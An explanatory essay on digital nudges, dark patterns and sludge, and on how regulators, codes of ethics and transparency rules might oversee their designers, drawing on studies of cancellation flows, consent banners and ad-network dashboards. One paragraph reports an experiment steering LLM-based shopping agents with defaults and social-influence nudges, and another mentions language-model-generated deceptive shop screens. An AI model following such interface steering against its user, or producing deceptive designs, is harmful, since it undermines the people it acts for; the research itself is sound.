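# Who oversees the designers of digital nudges? Authorities, codes of ethics and transparency rules

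## What is a digital nudge, and who designs it?

A digital nudge is a feature of a website, app or other digital service that predictably shifts what people choose, without removing any option or making one much more costly. Examples include a pre-ticked box, the order of results on a search page, and a large "Accept" button beside a small "Decline" link. The idea comes from behavioural economics, which studies how people actually make decisions, and became widely known through a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Designers have since used it both to save household energy and to sell airline extras.

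### Choice architecture and nudges

*Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) begins with an invented example. Carolyn, who runs food services for a city's schools, rearranges the dishes in school cafeterias without changing the menu, and in the example consumption of many items rises or falls by as much as 25 percent. She has changed the choice architecture, which is the way a setting presents options to someone who has to choose, including their order, the defaults, the wording and the effort each option takes. That makes her a choice architect, or nudger, and she cannot avoid being one because the food has to be arranged somehow. Online, choice architecture includes the order of products in search results, a preselected option, and the number of steps it takes to cancel a subscription. These examples come from *Online Choice Architecture* (2022), by the UK's competition and consumer regulator,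 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

A nudge, in Thaler and Sunstein's definition, is any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without removing any options or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. One digital example comes from their own employer, the University of Chicago, where staff chose their benefits online each November. If they forgot, their contribution to one savings programme went back to zero. Thaler and Sunstein raised this with three senior administrators, and the group agreed to make "same as last year" the default. An employee who had contributed $1,000 and then did nothing would now contribute $1,000 again, and could still stop at any time.

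In *Digital Nudging*, Weinmann, Schneider and vom Brocke (2016) apply the idea of nudging to screens. They define digital nudging as the use of interface elements to guide behaviour wherever a digital system asks people for a judgement or decision. One of their examples is Square, a mobile payment app that selects "tipping" by default, so customers who do not want to tip have to select "no tipping". Tips went up, especially in places where people had rarely tipped before.

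### Does a nudge have to help the person it steers?

The money in the Square example goes to someone other than the customer. Whether that matters depends on whose definition one uses.

Thaler and Sunstein's one-sentence definition of a nudge does not require that it benefit the person nudged. That requirement comes from "libertarian paternalism", the political programme they attach to the definition, under which choice architects should leave people free to choose while steering them towards what makes them better off, "as judged by themselves". Many readers treat the requirement as part of the definition. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, take nudging in the original sense to be always for the benefit of the people nudged. They add that, on a strict reading, an airline website that pushes passengers towards non-essential extras is not nudging. Weinmann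 and colleagues describe the same kind of website and call its designs "unethical nudges", which implies that a nudge can work against the chooser.

Meske and Amojo (2020), in *Ethical Guidelines for the Construction of Digital Nudges*, trace two possible definitions of a nudge to an analysis by Hansen. Under the first, the nudger must act in the interests of the person nudged. Under the second, a nudge is any attempt to influence judgement or behaviour in a predictable way that works because human rationality is limited, regardless of who benefits. Meske and Amojo find the second more suitable for practical use because people have long used nudges to serve third parties.

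The second definition is also safer for questions of oversight. If "nudge" covered only benign designs, calling a design a nudge would assume what an inspector has to find out. In this wider sense, a market nudge is a nudge that a firm uses for its own commercial ends. It may also benefit the customer, as when a shop recommends a book that the customer buys and enjoys.

### Dark patterns, sludge and hypernudges

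Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that get people to do things they did not mean to do. According to *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026), he now calls them "deceptive patterns" because of the negative associations of the word "dark". Both terms refer to interface designs that lead users to outcomes they do not want but that benefit the service. One example in the paper is a settings page where the user has to click 32 buttons to turn off all notifications.

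The range of such designs is wide. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries, sorts them into seven categories in the OECD's *Dark commercial patterns* (2022):

- forced action, such as making people register before they can use a function
- interface interference, such as giving visual prominence to the option the business prefers
- nagging, or repeating a request until the user gives in
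- obstruction, such as easy sign-up with hard cancellation
- sneaking, such as adding compulsory charges at the last step
- social proof, such as notices about what other customers have just bought
- urgency, such as a countdown timer

Not all of these deceive anyone. A button that reads "No thanks, I like paying full price" tries to shame the user quite openly.

Writers disagree about whether a deceptive pattern has to be intentional. Baroni and colleagues say it does, and they use intention to distinguish deceptive patterns from "anti-patterns", which are merely bad designs by people who did not know better, such as a phone layout stretched across a desktop monitor. The OECD leaves intention out of its working definition because designers often bear no malice and sometimes no human designer is actively involved. The CMA also declines to separate deliberate from accidental cases, because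 the impact is often the same. This approach is more practical for an authority, which can inspect a screen but would have to reconstruct a motive from the firm's written records.

Sludge is friction in choice architecture that makes it harder for people to do what they want. The standard digital case is a service that people can join online but can leave only by phone, by letter or in person. *What is sludge?* (Newall, 2022) compares several meanings of the word. Sunstein uses it only for friction, and allows that some friction is good for people, for instance when it slows down an impulsive act. Thaler uses it for nearly any harmful steering, including Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme, and in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) describes sludge as "nudging for evil".

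The broad and narrow meanings of sludge classify some gambling menus differently. Online betting sites let customers cap their own deposits, and the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a UK government unit, found menus that suggested caps of up to £100,000 a month. When the team replaced the menu with an empty box, the average cap fell by 40 percent. The menu put no obstacle in anyone's way, so it is sludge under Thaler's broad definition but not under Sunstein's narrow one. Newall prefers the broad meaning, partly because it would draw more behavioural researchers to cases like this one. The advantage of the narrow meaning is that it keeps sludge distinct from dark patterns. Under the narrow meaning, the gambling menu is a dark pattern, and phone-only cancellation is usually both a dark pattern and sludge.

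The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the last of these terms. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) defines a hypernudge as a nudge that software personalises and continually updates using data about the user. Yeung contrasts a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump treats every vehicle alike, including ambulances. When a driver ignores a suggestion from Google Maps, the software calculates a new one from the car's position and live traffic data, and the record of what the driver did can be used for other purposes. A hump also affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a single algorithmic hypernudge on Facebook can reach millions of people at once. Thaler, by contrast, offers smartphone navigation as a model of the good nudge, since the driver picks the destination and is free to decline the advice. The two accounts are compatible because Thaler is describing what the driver can do, while Yeung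 is asking who configures the suggestions and for whose benefit.

### Automatic and deliberate thinking

Most explanations of why nudges work are based on a distinction between two kinds of thinking. Automatic thinking is fast, effortless and largely unconscious; people use it to duck when a ball comes at them. Deliberate thinking is slow, effortful and self-aware; people need it to multiply 411 by 37. Psychologists often call the two System 1 and System 2. Thaler and Sunstein illustrate the difference with a puzzle. A bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people's first answer is 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which takes only a moment's checking to find. Many nudges rely on automatic thinking, as a default does when someone clicks past it. Meske and Amojo point out that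 others prompt deliberate thinking. A message asking "Do you really want to share this?" would be an example. Researchers generally place dark patterns among the nudges that rely on automatic thinking.

### Who the choice architects are

The obvious choice architects are the product teams inside firms. The CMA lists user experience and interaction designers, content designers and marketers. Schneider, Weinmann and vom Brocke (2018), in *Digital Nudging*, add software engineers, who influence people's decisions "knowingly or unknowingly". For example, an engineer who lists delivery options alphabetically may affect which one people choose without intending to.

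Other companies design some of what a firm's users see. The OECD describes companies that supply online shops with plugins for scarcity messages and notices of other people's purchases, and consent management platforms, which run the cookie notices on other firms' websites. These platforms emerged in response to the European Union's data protection law, and researchers have found dark patterns in their notices as well. A small shop that installs such a component becomes responsible for a screen its staff did not design.

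Governments are choice architects whenever they write a form or set a default, for instance in retirement saving. They also produce sludge. According to Newall's summary, Sunstein's examples include complicated student aid forms and long queues to vote.

Software now does part of the design work. In an A/B test, a firm shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one that performs better; machine learning can speed this up. Recommender systems, the programs that pick which films or products to show, also shape choices directly. Jesse and Jannach point out that these systems hide most of the catalogue and rank the rest, both known ways to nudge. Language models can also write the screens that users see. *Deception at Scale* (2025) examined about a thousand online shop components that such models had generated, including a membership cancellation screen that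 stressed the benefits the user was about to lose.

### A subscription that takes six screens to cancel

An invented streaming service shows how these pieces fit together inside one firm. A visitor starts a subscription with one click. To cancel, the subscriber goes through six screens:

1. An account page with the cancellation link at the very bottom.
2. A reminder of the series the subscriber has not finished.
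3. An offer of three months at half price.
4. A suggestion to pause the subscription instead.
5. A question about the reason for leaving, which the subscriber has to answer to continue.
6. A large coloured button marked "Keep my plan", above a small grey link marked "Cancel".

The option to leave never disappears, and some subscribers will be glad of the discount or the pause. But Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid, and they accept designs that demand mental effort only if they demand little. One screen passes that test, but six in a row probably do not. The definition sets no limit on the number of screens. The sequence is sludge in the narrow sense and closely matches the OECD's description of obstruction.

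Three people in the firm produce this sequence. A manager sets the retention target, say that no more than 4 percent of subscribers may leave in a month, and probably never looks at the screens. A designer chooses the screens' order, wording and colours with that target in mind. An analyst tests the results. Suppose 20,000 people click "cancel" in a month, and the analyst sends half of them through five screens and half through six. In the first group, 2,000 people stay, and in the second, 2,300. The sixth screen has retained 300 more subscribers, worth $3,000 a month at $10 each, so the firm keeps it. The test doesn't show how many of those 300 changed their minds and how many gave up. The analyst could find out by asking them, or by counting how many come back to cancel the following week, but nobody has a reason to, given the retention target.

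Firms choose designs this way. In a 2015 experiment cited by the OECD, a US ticket reseller found that customers spent over 20 percent more when it hid compulsory fees until the end of the purchase. The company went back to hiding them.

This can happen without any of the three employees wanting to trap anyone. Research cited by the OECD found that designers often feel motivated to act ethically, but that commercial pressure limits what they can do. *Deception at Scale* makes the stronger claim that deceptive design becomes almost inevitable for designers where a firm measures success only by business outcomes. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since plenty of online businesses succeed without dark patterns, but it describes the streaming service well, where a designer who objected to the sixth screen would be arguing against a business metric.

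These people face three kinds of outside constraint. Authorities, such as consumer protection and data protection regulators, can investigate the firm and enforce the law against it, and might make it cut the six screens to one. Codes of ethics are standards that designers, firms or professional bodies adopt for themselves, and a code might give the designer grounds to refuse to design the sixth screen. Transparency rules require the firm to disclose how it steers people, for example by telling subscribers at the start how many steps there are and that the firm built them to keep people from leaving.

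## Why would designers of nudges need oversight?

Regulators, codes of ethics and disclosure rules take money and effort, so they need a justification. Sunstein's best-known defence of nudging seems to weaken the case for them. If choice architecture is unavoidable, as he argues, complaining about its designers may look futile.

### Someone always designs the screen

Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies to ten papers on nudging, including the worry that nudges weaken people's control over their own lives. He answers that people always choose within some choice architecture. Any shop displays some goods before others. Even the numbering of television channels matters, since people are more likely to choose channel 2 or 3 than channel 150 or 200, although switching takes almost no effort. Any website layout also affects what visitors choose and whether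 they choose at all. In a short essay on Verfassungsblog, *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), Sunstein concludes that it is "pointless to object to choice architecture or nudging as such".

A streaming service has to put its cancellation link somewhere, and the position will affect how many subscribers find it. Nobody can build a page that has no influence on its users, so a critic can't reasonably ask for one.

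Needing a cancellation process doesn't justify a firm's use of six cancellation screens, which it could easily avoid. Designers can also do without some kinds of nudge. A form has to list one option above the other, for example, but it doesn't have to tick either in advance. Designers' choices can be overseen even though some design is unavoidable, just as cities inspect buildings.

In the Verfassungsblog essay, Sunstein accepts objections to particular nudges and to the goals behind them. He gives the example of a country that counts every voter as supporting the incumbent unless the voter states otherwise, a rule that would be wrong even though voters could opt out. He also calls transparency and accountability "indispensable safeguards".

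Members of the public draw similar distinctions. Hagman and colleagues surveyed 952 people in Sweden and the United States. About 76 percent of the Americans accepted a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, but only 46 percent accepted a climate fee that an airline adds to the fare unless the traveller removes it. Sunstein, who discusses the survey, explains the difference by arguing that people object when a designer uses their inattention against them, at least where money or a moral question is at stake.

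If anything, the case for oversight is stronger because steering is unavoidable. People can't protect themselves by escaping it, so it matters a good deal who steers them and for what purpose.

### Why firms may be a bigger threat than governments

Most philosophical critics of nudging have had governments in mind, but the philosophers Viktor Ivanković and Bart Engelen argue that market nudges threaten personal autonomy more than government nudges do. They use John Christman's account of autonomy, in which, roughly, a preference is a person's own if she would not have resisted the way it formed had she noticed it, and if nothing stopped her from reflecting on it. A shopper who lets the shelf layout pick her brand of pasta can pass this test, because she doesn't much care which brand she buys. Someone trying to save money who keeps paying for a subscription because he missed a small grey link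 probably fails it.

Ivanković and Engelen's main reason is that democratic governments work under stricter institutions than firms do. They don't assume that officials are better people than marketers. People expect a democratic government to keep its nudges easy to resist, to respect citizens' own view of their interests, and to defend its nudges in public. Elections, a free press and rules for civil servants help enforce those expectations. People don't expect the same of a firm, which will respect its customers' interests when that is profitable.

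Firms also have a stronger motive to nudge than governments do. A government can fine people who don't pay their taxes, but a shop can't force anyone to buy, so it has to inform, persuade or nudge. It has good reason to keep the nudge unnoticed. Ivanković and Engelen cite the psychologist Dan Ariely's test of a subscription offer from *The Economist* with three options: web access for $59, the print edition for $125, or both for $125. Of 100 students, 84 chose the combined offer. When Ariely removed the print-only option, which nobody had any reason to choose, only 32 did. Firms have refined such techniques for far longer than governments, with bigger budgets, and they influence many more everyday decisions.

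Ivanković and Engelen also point to the number of market nudges, which they call "nudge stacking". Each competitor nudges because the others do. One countdown timer may be easy to ignore, but resisting dozens of nudges a day takes attention that people need for other things. Ivanković and Engelen suspect that this is hardest on poor people, whose attention is already taken up with money problems. Over time, so many nudges might change what people value, though Ivanković and Engelen find this most plausible in extreme cases, such as casinos designed to keep people gambling. They admit that researchers have yet to establish how people cope with stacked nudges, so this part of the argument is still a hypothesis.

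The philosopher Mark White takes the opposite view. He argues that a government that nudges presumes to know what is good for you, while a business openly wants your money, so you know to be on your guard. Ivanković and Engelen answer that a general expectation of being manipulated doesn't help customers much, because they can have it without knowing which techniques a site is using or how to resist them.

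Ivanković and Engelen limit the comparison with governments to well-functioning liberal democracies, and the philosopher Andreas Schmidt's concern about uncontrolled power applies to states as well as to firms. But firms need oversight however they compare with governments, because they have strong reasons to exploit people's mistakes and, without regulation, there are few institutions to stop them.

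### What digital delivery changes

In *Digital Nudging: Potential and Pitfalls*, the legal scholar Avishalom Tor (2022) adds reasons specific to software. He begins with the monthly letters that some American households receive comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. An app can update that comparison constantly and tailor it to the household. Researchers have also used Facebook "likes" to predict traits such as extraversion with some accuracy, and a firm could then design its nudges around those traits. Yeung's hypernudge takes this personalisation further.

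A more effective nudge isn't necessarily better for the person it influences. A household that turns down the heating because it already wanted to save energy gains, but one that does so only to avoid its neighbours' disapproval may lose more in comfort than it saves. Tor describes a Japanese contact-tracing app from the COVID-19 pandemic that displayed a digital artwork, which grew more elaborate with each app user who joined a group. This also revealed who in the group hadn't installed the app, and some people may have given up their privacy only because of that pressure.

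Personalisation also makes harm harder to detect. A machine-learning system designed to reduce energy use might choose to nudge customers who want to save energy, customers who use a lot of it, or customers who give in easily to repeated reminders. The first group probably benefits, but the last may not. Tor points out that it may be impossible to tell afterwards why the system picked a given person, beyond its prediction that the nudge would work. An inspector who looked only at the screen would see the same message in every case.

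Most digital nudges also pass through private companies, even when a government or charity is behind them, and those companies can influence what the nudges are for. Tor worries that platforms could quietly promote one side of a contested question, such as abortion or COVID boosters for young children, without public debate and with few legal limits, especially in the United States.

Much of this concerns what digital nudges could do, and Tor offers only limited evidence that they are more powerful than nudges on paper. But digital nudges are hard to inspect, which is a problem whether or not they are more powerful.

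### How far dark patterns change what people do

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz. They offered Americans taking an online survey a data protection and identity theft plan, and revealed only at the end that the offer was not real. One group could simply accept or decline. A second saw a mild dark pattern, which made accepting easier than declining, for instance by labelling acceptance as "recommended". A third saw an aggressive version with extra screens to get through before they could refuse. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator:

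| Version of the offer | Acceptance rate | Acceptance rate if people who quit count as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The neutral version shows roughly how many people want the plan when asked plainly. The mild version more than doubled that number, so more than half of those who accepted it would presumably have turned down a plain offer. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, adds that Luguri and Strahilevitz found less educated participants particularly susceptible. The most effective techniques were hidden information, trick questions and obstruction.

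The experiment measured whether people agreed to a plan, not how much money they lost, and some might have cancelled before paying much. But the ticket reseller's customers were making real purchases, and they spent more when it hid its fees.

### How common dark patterns are

Estimates of how many sites use dark patterns range from about a tenth to nearly all. The lowest comes from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built software to find products, add them to the cart and go to the checkout on about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites. The software collected text from around 53,000 product pages and grouped similar phrases, which the researchers then read. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11 percent of those checked. More popular sites were more likely to have them.

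That was a minimum, because the method could not detect tricks of colour or layout. The researchers also checked which patterns were deceptive and found misleading messages on 183 sites, such as a countdown for an offer that continued after the countdown ended. They also identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with dark patterns. Two of these companies openly advertised features for deceptive messages.

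Later counts are much higher. A 2022 study for the European Commission found at least one dark pattern in 97 percent of the most popular sites and apps among EU consumers, according to a summary reproduced on the website Deceptive Patterns. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission and authorities from other countries reviewed 642 sites and subscription apps. The Record's *FTC audit of websites and apps finds three-fourths use dark patterns* reports that 76 percent had at least one possible dark pattern and 67 percent had several.

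These figures don't show a rise from 11 percent to 97, because the studies looked at different services and counted different things. Dickinson criticizes the broad definition in a 2020 study by Di Geronimo and colleagues, which found dark patterns in 95 percent of 240 popular apps. The study counted any design that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user. That includes much of what a free app does to make money, and it is far broader than the law on fraud and deception. Such studies can show how common a style of design is, but not how much of it is illegal. By contrast, the 2019 crawl found deceptive messages on 183 sites, under 2 percent of the total.

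Newer detection software detects some of what that crawl missed. One system follows cookie notices through several screens and monitors the cookies, which helps it catch a "reject" button that doesn't work. Its developers ran it on 14,000 websites and found that newer tricks, such as making people pay to refuse tracking, were widespread.

### Whether competition would be enough

One argument against oversight is that firms with bad designs will lose customers. The economist Robert Sugden defends markets by arguing that a business profits only by offering something people are willing to buy. A customer who feels cheated can shop elsewhere and warn others. Dickinson agrees that people dislike and mistrust services once they know those services use dark patterns.

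Luguri and Strahilevitz's figures offer some support for this. The gap between the two acceptance rates for the aggressive version implies that about one in eight people walked away. Even so, for every 1,000 people shown each version, the neutral one would have sold 110 plans and the aggressive one 370. A firm using the aggressive version would end up worse off only if it lost a great deal of later business. The mild version more than doubled sales and drove almost nobody away, so competition would do the least to discourage it.

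Market discipline also requires customers to notice what happened to them and act on it. In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) tested whether 406 people in the UK would notice. They showed each person ten screens for 10 to 40 seconds, nine of them with dark patterns, and asked what might influence a user and why the firm had done it. They then explained the designs and asked people how likely they were to be influenced. Participants were generally aware that designs could manipulate them but were vague about the harm, and being aware did not enable them to resist. The finding about resistance rests on people's own predictions, which are a weak guide to behaviour. There was also a hint that people who spot dark patterns more easily protect themselves better, so education might help a little.

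In some markets, competition makes things worse. Sunstein himself has argued that a company offering simple, clear terms for products such as credit cards and mortgages may lose out to rivals that profit from customers' mistakes.

Sometimes neither the designer nor the customer notices the problem. Dickinson gives the example of a test in which swapping the "yes" and "no" buttons increases sign-ups to a mailing list, but only because people click the wrong one. Like the streaming service's analyst, the designer sees only the increase, and customers who don't notice their mistake won't complain.

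Reputation probably works best as a check on sellers when people buy something often and can judge it easily. A bookshop that keeps recommending bad books will lose its regulars. Reputation works much less well for one-off purchases, hidden charges and cancellation, since a customer who is cancelling is leaving anyway.

### Whether nudges are too weak to matter

A different reply is that nudges hardly work. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually describe as small to medium. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which tends to inflate the published average. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for this bias later that year, the average fell to 0.04, too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

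Other evidence suggests that nudges have modest effects. Tor cites a review of trials by government nudge units, which found much smaller effects than those reported in the academic literature. The review left out defaults, which Tor calls a notable exception because they often change choices substantially.

An average across hundreds of reminders, labels and defaults is a poor guide to what firms do, though, because a firm tests several nudges and keeps whichever makes the most money. It also doesn't need to get the result into a journal. The nudges in those studies were mostly meant to help people, whereas a firm can use obstruction and trick questions. The published experiments on dark patterns may exaggerate too, but the 26 percent figure could be much lower and still be above 11 percent.

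Small effects can also make a lot of money. The streaming service's sixth screen raised the share of subscribers who stayed from 20 to 23 percent. On the scale that Mertens and Maier used, that effect is at most about 0.1, much closer to Maier's estimate than to Mertens's. The firm still earned enough from the screen to keep it. A platform with a hundred million users would profit from a far weaker nudge.

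If a design has no effect, the firm loses nothing by dropping it. But enforcement takes an authority's time, so the dispute over effect sizes is a good reason for regulators to set priorities. They should start with defaults, hidden charges and obstruction, where the evidence of an effect is strongest, and should not pursue the colour of most buttons.

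## Can a nudger be nudged?

If nudges steer users, an obvious idea is to steer designers with nudges as well. One objection holds that this makes no sense, because nobody designs a nudge without thinking about it. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Nudges work on automatic thinking.
2. Creating a nudge is a deliberate act.
3. Nudges cannot steer deliberate acts.
4. Nudging the nudger is therefore incoherent.

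The argument that a nudger can't be nudged has no well-known author, but writers on nudging have supplied its first two steps. Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024), in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, write that nudges exploit fast, intuitive thinking and try to bypass people's rational processes. *Exploring the behavioural political economy of nudging* defines a nudge as a deliberately modified part of the choice architecture. Together, these steps make the conclusion tempting, because a customer can click past a pre-ticked box without noticing it, but the designer who ticked it presumably knew what it was for.

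### Two meanings of the phrase

"Nudging the nudger" can mean literally nudging a designer. For example, a default in the design software or a reworded menu might make one layout more likely while leaving the designer free to pick another. People can also use the phrase loosely for anything that constrains designers, including fines, audits and professional codes. *Nudging the Nudger* (Dudley and Xie, 2020) applies it to the institutions in which regulators, who have their own biases, make decisions.

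The objection applies only to literal nudges. A fine for a deliberately dishonest checkout page still makes sense, just as a speeding fine does when drivers speed on purpose. Even if the objection succeeded completely, authorities, codes of ethics and transparency rules would still be available, and regulators would lose only an extra tool. That would still be a loss, since no authority can inspect every screen, and a default that improves thousands of designs at once costs very little.

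### Nudges that make people think

The claim that nudges work on automatic thinking is partly right. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) divides nudges into two types. Type 1 nudges change behaviour that people carry out without thinking. For example, customers eat less when a cafeteria switches to smaller plates, because they fill and finish their plates out of habit. Type 2 nudges use automatic thinking to prompt deliberate thinking. For example, a picture of a fly in a urinal catches a man's eye automatically, and he then decides whether to aim at it.

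Hansen and Jespersen also ask whether the person could reasonably work out, from the nudge itself, what it is for and how it works. They call a nudge transparent if so. The two distinctions together give four kinds of nudge:

| | Transparent | Non-transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (no deliberate thinking needed) | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Smaller plates in a cafeteria |
| Type 2 (engages deliberate thinking) | "Look right" painted on a London street | Wording that makes one medical treatment sound safer |

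All four kinds of nudge begin with automatic thinking. But the objection holds only if nudges work on automatic thinking alone, and type 2 nudges are counterexamples.

Deliberate thinking also depends on automatic thinking for its material. In Hansen and Jespersen's example, a person on a smelly street decides to hold their breath, but they noticed the smell without deciding to. Similarly, a designer comparing two layouts weighs the considerations that have come to her attention, and other people can influence which ones do. Her design software might nudge her by making her think, for example with the message "This page has no button for refusing. Publish anyway?"

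A recent experiment on AI shopping agents suggests that whether careful thinking protects against a nudge can depend on the nudge. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents, running on six language models, each choose six products in a simulated grocery shop. Some agents saw a default and others a social-influence nudge, and the researchers set the models' step-by-step reasoning to either none or high. With more reasoning, the agents followed defaults less but social influence more. The comparison with people is only an analogy, since Halimeh and colleagues do not claim that the agents think as people do.

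### A consent banner built from a template

The claim that nudges can't steer deliberate acts is the weakest part of the objection, because it depends on confusing two meanings of "deliberate", intended and carefully thought through. People intend plenty of things whose details they never think about.

Suppose a designer at a local news site has to add a cookie banner by Friday. She knows the banner is meant to get permission for advertising trackers. She opens an account with a consent management platform and picks its standard template, which has a bright "Accept all" button and a small grey "Settings" link. Visitors who want to refuse must follow the link to a second screen. The platform offers a "Reject all" button but leaves it off by default. The account's dashboard shows the percentage of visitors who accept. She adds the site's logo, corrects a typo and publishes the banner.

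The designer created the consent banner on purpose, but she probably never decided that accepting should take one click and refusing three. She took that from the template, which has the "Reject all" button switched off, and she took her idea of a successful banner from the dashboard. If the platform switches "Reject all" on by default, the next designer in a hurry will publish a banner with two equal buttons. If the dashboard also shows how many visitors later withdraw their consent, designers may start to care about that number. Either change could alter the banner without altering anyone's reason for making it. Both would be nudges, because a designer could reverse the default or ignore the number with almost no effort.

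A defender of the objection could answer that the banner's designer didn't deliberately create *that* nudge, since she never thought about the number of clicks. That seems fair, but it gives up the claim that creating a nudge is always deliberate. If "deliberate" means that she intended to make a banner, she can act deliberately and still follow a default. If it means that she thought through every detail, many nudges have no deliberate creator. The engineer's alphabetical list of delivery options is one example. With machine learning, often nobody designs the nudge in advance, as Ganapini and Panai (2023) point out in *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*. The objection needs one meaning of "deliberate" that covers everyone who creates a nudge and rules out following a default, and there doesn't seem to be one.

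People even nudge themselves on purpose. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, argue that people can often turn nudges into "self-nudges" by arranging their own surroundings. Someone who moves the biscuits to the top shelf and then eats fewer of them is both the nudger and the person nudged.

The invented designer has real counterparts in the many app developers who earn money by showing advertisements from an ad network, a company that matches apps with advertisers. The developer chooses in the network's dashboard what data the app's users will give up. According to research reviewed in *Deciding on Personalized Ads* (Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea, 2021), developers tend to keep the defaults on such platforms without fully considering the consequences for privacy. The defaults favour personalised advertising, which uses more personal data and is worth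 more to the network, so the network is already nudging the developer for commercial reasons. For *Developers Are Responsible*, Tahaei and Vaniea (2021) went through the guidance pages of four popular ad networks with an experienced Android developer. They found that the guidance concentrated on legal compliance and put responsibility for privacy decisions on the developer.

### What app developers chose under six wordings

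Tahaei and colleagues tested whether the wording of such a dashboard changes what developers choose. In January 2021 they recruited 400 people who had developed mobile apps, most through the survey site Prolific and the rest by emailing contributors to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each participant imagined being part-owner of a small software company about to publish two apps, a game and a personal finance manager. An assistant from a fictional ad network called Acme then asked how to set up the advertising in each app. One question offered a choice between personalised and non-personalised ads. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six wordings of that question and kept everything else the same.

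| How the question described the two options | Participants | Share of choices for non-personalised ads |
|---|---|---|
| Higher or lower revenue | 65 | 25% |
| Personalised or non-personalised (neutral) | 66 | 31% |
| With a "personalised" or "non-personalised" tag that users would see in the app store | 68 | 39% |
| Higher revenue or higher user privacy | 67 | 45% |
| Unrestricted or restricted data processing | 67 | 51% |
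| Lower or higher user privacy | 67 | 69% |

Only the data-processing wording and the wording that mentioned privacy alone differed significantly from the neutral version. Tahaei and colleagues report that the privacy wording made participants "11.06 times" more likely to choose non-personalised ads. This figure is an odds ratio, adjusted for participants' backgrounds and for each person answering twice. The share choosing those ads slightly more than doubled, from 31% to 69%, which is still a very large effect for a few words on a settings page.

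Participants' explanations of their choices are the best evidence against the objection. In the neutral group, 13 of 66 people mentioned user privacy as a reason, compared with 48 of 67 in the group that saw the privacy wording. These people had thought about their choice and could give a reason for it, and the wording had influenced which reason came to mind. The wording looks like what Hansen and Jespersen call a type 2 nudge, though part of its effect may come from plain information, since it also explained what data the ads would use.

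The revenue wording made no significant difference, probably because developers think about revenue anyway. Nearly half of the neutral group gave it as a reason without prompting. When the question set revenue directly against privacy, 45 percent chose non-personalised ads, well below the 69 percent for privacy alone and not quite distinguishable from the share for the neutral version. One participant who chose the private option called it a tough decision and wrote that a higher payout would have changed their answer.

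That suggests the result may not generalize. The apps were imaginary, and nobody lost income by choosing privacy. Fewer than half of the participants worked as software developers, although 69 percent had added an advertising library to an app before. In a real company, the revenue figures would be on another screen or a manager would bring them up, so the mixed wording may be the more realistic test.

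Tahaei and colleagues based two of the wordings on pages that Google's ad network, AdMob, gave developers. The neutral version followed the page on complying with European law, and the data-processing version followed the page on Californian law. In the experiment, 51 percent of choices were non-personalised with the Californian wording, compared with 31 percent with the European wording. If something similar happens in practice, a network's wording affects the privacy of many people who will never see the dashboard.

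In a newer study, *Nudging Developers Toward Privacy*, Akgul and Mazurek (2026) gave 42 app developers personalised reports on what users had written about privacy in reviews of their apps, with trends over time and comparisons with similar apps. Twenty-nine said the report had increased their intention to do something about privacy, such as rewording a notice or removing a feature. The study recorded only intentions, so we don't know how many developers made these changes. It does show that a nudge for designers can consist of evidence for them to think about, without any trick.

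### Nudging the people who enforce the rules

A less direct approach is to nudge the people who oversee designers. Dimant and Shalvi (2022), in *Meta-Nudging Honesty*, use "meta-nudging" for nudges aimed at people with the authority to enforce good behaviour in others. They write about honesty in general and don't discuss interface designers. The nearest equivalent in software would be the manager who approves designs, or perhaps the app store employee who reviews new apps.

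Dimant and Shalvi see two advantages in nudging enforcers rather than cheaters. Cheaters have to be persuaded to give up what they gain by cheating, whereas enforcers don't have to give up those gains and may even enjoy having influence. People may also find pressure from within their own group less intrusive than an outside intervention. *The Ethics of Intracorporate Behavioral Ethics* describes corporate leaders who are starting to see behavioural techniques as a cheaper way of getting employees to comply with the law.

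The main experiment behind the idea is Dimant and Gesche's *Nudging Enforcers* (2021). In its first stage, pairs of participants competed in a lottery for a $2.50 bonus. One person in each pair had three tickets. The other rolled a virtual five-sided die and received as many tickets as they *reported* rolling, so they could improve their chances by lying. The researchers then asked 1,240 other Americans how severely to punish each possible lie, from 0 to 5 points, with each point taking 30 cents from the liar.

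Before deciding, some of these punishers read that most people in an earlier study had reported their roll truthfully, others read that most people thought truthful reporting was right, and a third group read neither message. The message about what people did raised punishment by about 3.5 percentage points of the maximum, and the one about what people thought right raised it by about 2.7 points, though the second effect was only marginally significant. For comparison, each extra ticket that a liar claimed raised punishment by about 10 points.

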